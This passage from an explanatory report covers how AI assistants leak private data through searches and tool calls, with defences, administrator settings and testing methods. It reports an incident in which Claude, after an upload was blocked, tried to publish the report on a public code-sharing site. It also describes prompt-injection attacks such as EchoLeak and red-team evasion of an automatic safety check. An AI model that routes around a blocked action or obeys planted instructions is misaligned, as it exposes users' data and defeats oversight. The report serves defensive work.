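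Better models will not recover all the losses, because many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the rules exist to prevent. Someone who wants an assistant to act on instructions from outside documents has to accept either the risk or a request for approval.

Some failures came from unneeded calls. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but the agent fetched the list of all channels. The list contained untrusted text, so the agent's later actions lost their trusted status and the software blocked the task. Under FIDES, an assistant that retrieves only what it needs therefore completes more tasks.

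With the rules in force, Costa and colleagues found that no attack really succeeded. AgentDojo counted three successes, but the researchers judged that the rules allowed these or that the software had in fact blocked them. This is strong evidence that the rules work when the labels are right. However, the labels in the test were unusually good because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack used, while a deployer has to label data without knowing where the next attack will appear.

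Even with FIDES, hidden text in an email can make a summary false or empty. An observer who sees the order of an agent's calls may also infer something from it, much as in the mosaic effect. FIDES's guarantee does not cover timing or message size.

A simpler defence in AgentDojo gave much of the protection. Asking the model, before it starts, to set aside every tool the task does not need cut successful attacks from 152 to 20. This cannot guarantee protection, because a task may need the same tool the attacker wants to use, but a deployer can add the defence without labelling any data.

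### When one necessary fetch is enough

Cutting unneeded calls does not prevent every attack. Many requests require the assistant to open at least one page, and an attacker who has taken over that page will reach the assistant however few others it opens. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak each began with an email, so visiting fewer websites would not have made an assistant any safer from them.

Despite this objection, the other fetches still carry some risk. With the lower figures used above, the risk is 0.15% for fifty fetches, 0.015% for five and 0.003% for one. If the formula holds, going from fifty to one removes 98% of the risk. The actual reduction depends on which pages the assistant stops opening. It should be larger than the formula suggests if the assistant drops 49 obscure sites found by a search and keeps a government register, and smaller if it drops the register and keeps an obscure site.

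Removing unneeded calls is also the only one of these defences that should not reduce the number of tasks an assistant completes, because the tasks can be done without those calls. It is therefore a sensible first step, and the stricter limits can be reserved for the fetches that remain. For those, the deployer has to assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and make sure that the attacker either cannot reach private data or cannot send it out. In August 2026, after attack success rates had fallen for a year and a half, Willison (2026) still wanted to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

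The founder could do this by checking Brandt's registered name in a separate session that contains only the company's name. If the register's page were hostile, the attacker would learn that someone had looked up Brandt Holdings but could not access the contract.

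## Setting the rules for a deployment and testing them

A deployer can combine the remedies for unneeded calls, over-disclosure and injection into one policy that software applies to every external call. The policy described here has five gates, and a call goes out only if it passes all of them.

### Five gates in order

1. Is a call needed? The model proposes the call, and software enforces limits that an administrator has set, such as a maximum number of searches per request. By default, the assistant tries the conversation and the deployer's own files first. The gate is too loose if the assistant answers equally well with search switched off, and too strict if its answers are out of date.
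2. Is this recipient allowed? The administrator lists the permitted destinations, and software refuses all others by default. A failure shows up as an unlisted host in the record of outgoing traffic.
3. Which values may go? Software applies fixed rules to most values and asks the user about a few. If the user doesn't answer, it withholds the value. Failure shows when a planted fact turns up in an outgoing call or when bookings fail because a required detail is missing.
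4. What has this session already sent? Software keeps a record for each recipient, and the administrator decides which combinations are too revealing. By default, the software holds a call that would complete one. The gate has failed if someone who sees only the session's calls can work out the secret.
5. Has the assistant read untrusted text? Software marks the session once an outside page, email or document enters the model's context. From then on, it blocks any call that could carry private data to an address that neither the user nor the administrator chose. A failure shows when an instruction planted in a test page makes the assistant contact a test server.

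The model helps decide only whether a call is needed, because it is the part of the system that over-discloses and that an attacker can take over. This decision comes first, since a call that isn't sent requires no further checks. The values are checked before the call is added to the session record, so that the record contains what the recipient will receive.

If a gate stops a call, any replacement call has to start again at the first gate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive and Claude then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check stopped the second attempt. The report and the task were the same both times, so only a check of the recipient could distinguish the two calls.

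### A clinic and a shopping helper

The same gates can be strict or loose. The table compares an assistant that clinic staff use alongside patient records with one that helps consumers find shops.

| Gate | Clinic | Shopping helper |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Search is off unless the task requires current public information | Search is on for products and prices |
| Recipient | A few named hosts, such as the medicines regulator's | Any shop that the administrator has not blocked |
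| Values | No patient details, and no call if the software is unsure | Product, size and budget go freely; the user decides about name, phone number and address |
| Session record | One patient per session, with no memory between sessions | A limit on how many personal facts each shop receives |
| Untrusted text | No external calls after reading an outside document | Browsing continues, but the assistant cannot open email or files |

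The defaults differ because the mistakes have different consequences. A nurse loses a minute when a search is wrongly blocked, but sending a diagnosis by mistake can harm a patient for years. For the shopping helper, a blocked search may lose the sale, and a shop that learns someone's preferred chair fabric can do little with it. Even the loose setting should withhold health and family details unless the product requires them.

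The clinic could also search without contacting an outside search engine. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting, on by default in some regulated workspaces, that searches OpenAI's own stored copies of web pages. OpenAI already receives the prompt, so the search need not send information to another company. But the copies may be old, and OpenAI does not promise to refresh any particular page on a schedule, so the setting does not suit questions about recent drug recalls.

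### What OWASP and NIST recommend

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released one for AI agents in December 2025. The first entry is "agent goal hijack", and OWASP (2025) gives EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot, as an example. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains the accompanying principle of "least agency", which is to give an agent only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. Recommended measures include strict checks on inputs, minimal access rights and human oversight.

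Least agency supports the gates on need and recipients, but OWASP built the list around security incidents such as hijacked agents and leaked credentials. A deployer who worked only from the list could overlook an assistant that puts a diagnosis in a search query without being attacked.

On 9 November 2026, the US standards agency NIST (2026) published a draft that classifies attacks on AI systems, particularly agents, and describes mitigations. The public can comment until 18 December. The draft is meant to give future standards and practice guides a common vocabulary, so it doesn't list settings to adopt.

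NIST's planned "control overlays" should be more practical, because they adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) lists a volume on single agents and groups of agents, and gives 2027 as the series' completion date. A deployer writing a policy in December 2026 therefore has to rely mainly on the products' own settings.

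### What administrators can set

Most of these settings control whether an assistant may search at all. Administrators can switch off Copilot's web search for chosen groups of users and ChatGPT's for chosen roles. According to Anthropic's *Enable and use web search*, an owner must turn on search for a Team or Enterprise organisation before anyone there can use it. In earlier versions of Claude, members could then switch it on or off for each chat. The newest version has no such switch, so the model decides whether to search and does so "when it helps".

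Few settings check the data itself. Microsoft's do, letting administrators write a rule that blocks Copilot's web search when a user's prompt contains chosen kinds of sensitive data, such as passport numbers. Under this rule, Copilot can still answer from the organisation's files. A stricter rule makes Copilot refuse the prompt. Administrators can also define their own kinds of sensitive data, so Orme Textiles could add the name "Brandt Holdings".

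Both rules check only the text that the user types. If the founder uploads the contract and types "find the errors", neither rule blocks the prompt, even though the file contains both companies' names. Another Microsoft rule can keep files with a chosen confidentiality label out of Copilot's answers, but it covers only files stored in SharePoint or OneDrive.

Settings that restrict where an assistant can send data can also have gaps. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, an organisation's list of permitted network destinations does not apply to web search, page fetching or MCP tools in Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks. Listing three domains therefore does not limit Cowork to three recipients. Separate settings control search, and another list controls which sites Claude may visit in a browser.

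A feature that looks minor can send user data to another company. When Claude shows a map, Google receives a generic search request and the user's IP address, according to Anthropic's *Use visual and interactive content on Team and Enterprise plans*. Maps are on by default for Team plans and off by default for Enterprise plans.

The most restrictive option for untrusted text is OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, which limits ChatGPT to stored copies of web pages and disables deep research, agent mode and images from the web. This makes it harder for an attacker to get data out, but a hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still distort the answer. Lockdown Mode leaves memory on and does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

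Users with personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. In managed workspaces, administrators assign it through a role. They must also review connected apps, because the mode does not disable all of them. OpenAI advises against letting even a trusted app post or change anything if an attacker might be able to see the result.

Microsoft offers a narrower control, off by default, that stops Copilot from drawing on emails from outside the organisation when it answers. None of these settings tracks what a session has already disclosed, so a deployer who wants a gate based on earlier disclosures has to build one.

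### Users who approve every request

Human oversight often means asking the user to approve a call in a pop-up box. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people see so many of these boxes that they stop paying attention.

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless and should be approved. A controlled test provides better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

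Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but testers missed about five out of six even early on, so asking them less often would not be enough to make this kind of review reliable.

In the test, the human reviewers added little to the automatic check. They caught six commands that it had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

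These figures may not apply directly to privacy. The testers worked in a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose. They judged computer commands, which are harder to understand than a question like "Send your phone number to the Hotel Aurora?" Anthropic also sells the automatic check and does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the test. A deployer could run a similar experiment by placing a request for an unreasonable disclosure among ordinary requests and counting how many people refuse it.

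Too many permission prompts can also lead users to turn them off. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

People look more critically at a whole plan than at individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some plan rejections must be about quality and not safety, but the difference suggests that assistants should ask for approval once, before work begins. A travel assistant could say that it will compare hotels in Porto without naming the user, then send the user's name and dates to the hotel they pick. The software would have to enforce that plan.

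Some calls should be blocked even if the user approves them. Anthropic's automatic check has "hard denies" for actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To send them anyway, the user must leave automatic mode or run the command personally. Users' broadest permission rules also don't apply while the check is on.

An automatic check can also fail. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check, and Anthropic then strengthened it. The check still missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%. Rehberger's later attack on the same product succeeded more than half the time. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude can make no progress, the software goes back to asking the user. The user must then judge the most doubtful cases, perhaps late in a long session, although human reviewers did worse than the check in the test.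 Stopping the task would be safer for private data.

### Logs that become another copy

To enforce the policy and show that it works, the deployer needs records of what the assistant sent. Those records can reveal more than the calls do. Bing receives Copilot's queries without user identifiers, but Microsoft logs every query and lets administrators link it to the prompt and the response. An investigator needs that link to discover that Copilot added a coworker's name to a query. An intruder who reached the log would learn who asked and why, neither of which Bing receives.

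Copies can accumulate in places the administrator does not control. When Cowork runs on an employee's computer, it stores the conversation there, and Anthropic says administrators cannot delete it centrally. Organisations can also stream Cowork's tool calls and file activity to their monitoring software, which may belong to another company. Automatic safety checks in Cowork's browser can access the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may keep a copy of it.

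Shortening the logged text is not enough, since Mohammadi and colleagues found that 20-character summaries revealed nearly as much as the full calls. A safer log leaves out the values. For the Harbour Street search, it could record the time, the recipient, that the clinic's name was sent, and that the software removed a health detail from memory. This gives the deployer evidence for its duty to demonstrate compliance without storing a second copy of the diagnosis. The words "health detail" next to a user's account are still sensitive, so the deployer has to restrict access to the log and set a deletion date.

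The software must detect when a value in the session record repeats. It can store a keyed hash of each value, which is a code calculated from the value and a secret key. The same phone number always produces the same code, so the software can spot a repeat without storing the number. A hash without a key would offer little protection, because an intruder could calculate the code for every possible phone number and look for a match.

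A serious weakness of a log without values is that it will not show that a diagnosis was sent out if the software failed to recognise it. The deployer can address this by keeping full logs only for test accounts for invented people, where a complete record harms nobody.

### Testing with planted facts and paired tasks

A deployer can plant facts, as Dragos did, to find out what its assistant sends. The tester invents a user and puts a different unusual fact in each place the assistant can read: the prompt, the saved memory, an uploaded file and an email. If the assistant sends out one of these facts, the tester knows where it came from.

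The tester then records everything the assistant sends out, including page addresses, clicks, uploads and links in the answer, and searches it for the planted facts. The search has to cover other forms of each fact, because "Crohn's disease" might be sent as "inflammatory bowel disease", and an attack might encode a number as letters. Some planted facts should be ones the task requires, such as the clinic's name, because otherwise an assistant that sends nothing would pass.

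Tests with planted facts don't catch every call influenced by private data. Suppose the assistant knows that the user has bowel disease and, when asked for the clinic's opening hours, also opens a page about the disease. The assistant has typed nothing private, but the site's owner and the search provider may infer the illness.

Paired tasks can catch this. The tester runs the same request with and without the diagnosis in memory and compares the calls. Models vary between runs, so a single difference is weak evidence. If the assistant opened the page in nine of 20 runs with the diagnosis and in none of 20 without it, the diagnosis would almost certainly be the cause. Running the request again with search disabled shows whether the calls were needed.

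No single measure is enough, because a bad system can score well on any one of them.

| Measure | How a bad system can score well | What to read alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded calls | It never searches, even for opening hours | Task success |
| Unauthorised releases | It asks about every value, and users always agree | Questions asked |
| Task success | It sends everything it knows | Unauthorised releases |
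| Questions asked | It never asks, and sends whatever it likes | Unauthorised releases |

Testers should repeat at least part of the test whenever the model, the prompt or the set of tools changes. They also need separate tests for the last two gates. To test the session-record gate, they give an observer model only the calls and see whether it can guess the secret. To test the untrusted-text gate, they create a page with instructions to send a planted fact to a server they own, and see whether the assistant follows the instructions.

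### How many tests are enough

If an assistant leaks data in a fraction *p* of tasks, the probability that *n* independent tasks are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a true rate of 1%, the chance that 300 tasks are all clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so a tester who sees 300 clean tasks can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Claiming a rate below *p* at that confidence level requires about 3/p clean tasks, or about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%.

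These numbers apply only if the test finds no leaks. To allow for one leak and still support the 1% claim, the tester needs about 475 tasks, and to allow for two, about 630. The tester has to choose the number in advance, because adding tasks until the result looks good makes the confidence level meaningless. After fixing a leak, the tester needs new tasks, because the old ones show only that the assistant now handles requests the developers have already seen.

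Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Thirty requests run ten times each are much weaker evidence than 300 different requests. The test of Anthropic's automatic check that produced no successful attacks included 720 attempts but only 72 scenarios. The upper limit on the success rate would be 0.4% if all 720 attempts were treated as independent, but it is about 4% if each scenario counts as one observation.

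The tasks also have to resemble the requests that the assistant will receive. A test on restaurant bookings that finds no leaks doesn't show how the assistant handles questions about bankruptcy, so a deployer who wants to claim a leak rate below 1% for both needs 300 tasks of each kind. Even at that rate, a service with 10,000 requests a day could leak data in nearly 100 of them.

### An invented example with 50,000 calls a day

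Suppose an assistant sends 50,000 external calls a day, of which 30% are unneeded. Details that the recipient does not need appear in 80% of the needed calls and 80% of the unneeded ones. A release check removes those details from 90% of the calls that contain them, then lets the calls go out.

| Remedy | Calls sent | Calls with excess details |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Drop unneeded calls | 35,000 | 28,000 |
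| Release check | 50,000 | 4,000 |
| Both | 35,000 | 2,800 |

Dropping the unneeded calls leaves 35,000, and 80% of those is 28,000. The check alone leaves far fewer, 10% of 40,000, or 4,000. Dropping the unneeded calls as well removes only another 1,200, so someone looking only at the last column might decide it is hardly worth the effort.

But the check alone still lets 15,000 unneeded calls go out. If every unneeded call counts as a leak because its recipient didn't need to receive anything, those 15,000 calls and 2,800 of the needed ones bring the total to 17,800 leaking calls. Using both remedies reduces the total to 2,800, less than a sixth as many.

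The count also treats every leak as equally serious. The remaining 2,800 calls might reveal a taste for vegan food or contain the diagnoses that the check was worst at recognising. A deployer should therefore report the count separately for each level of sensitivity.

The table also leaves out disclosure that builds up over several calls. With both remedies, 32,200 calls a day count as clean, but three of them could together reveal a company's growth rate, as in the Lee's Market example. The table doesn't account for injection either. A hijacked call that sends an attacker the contents of an inbox would count as one leaking call, the same as a weather query containing a street address.
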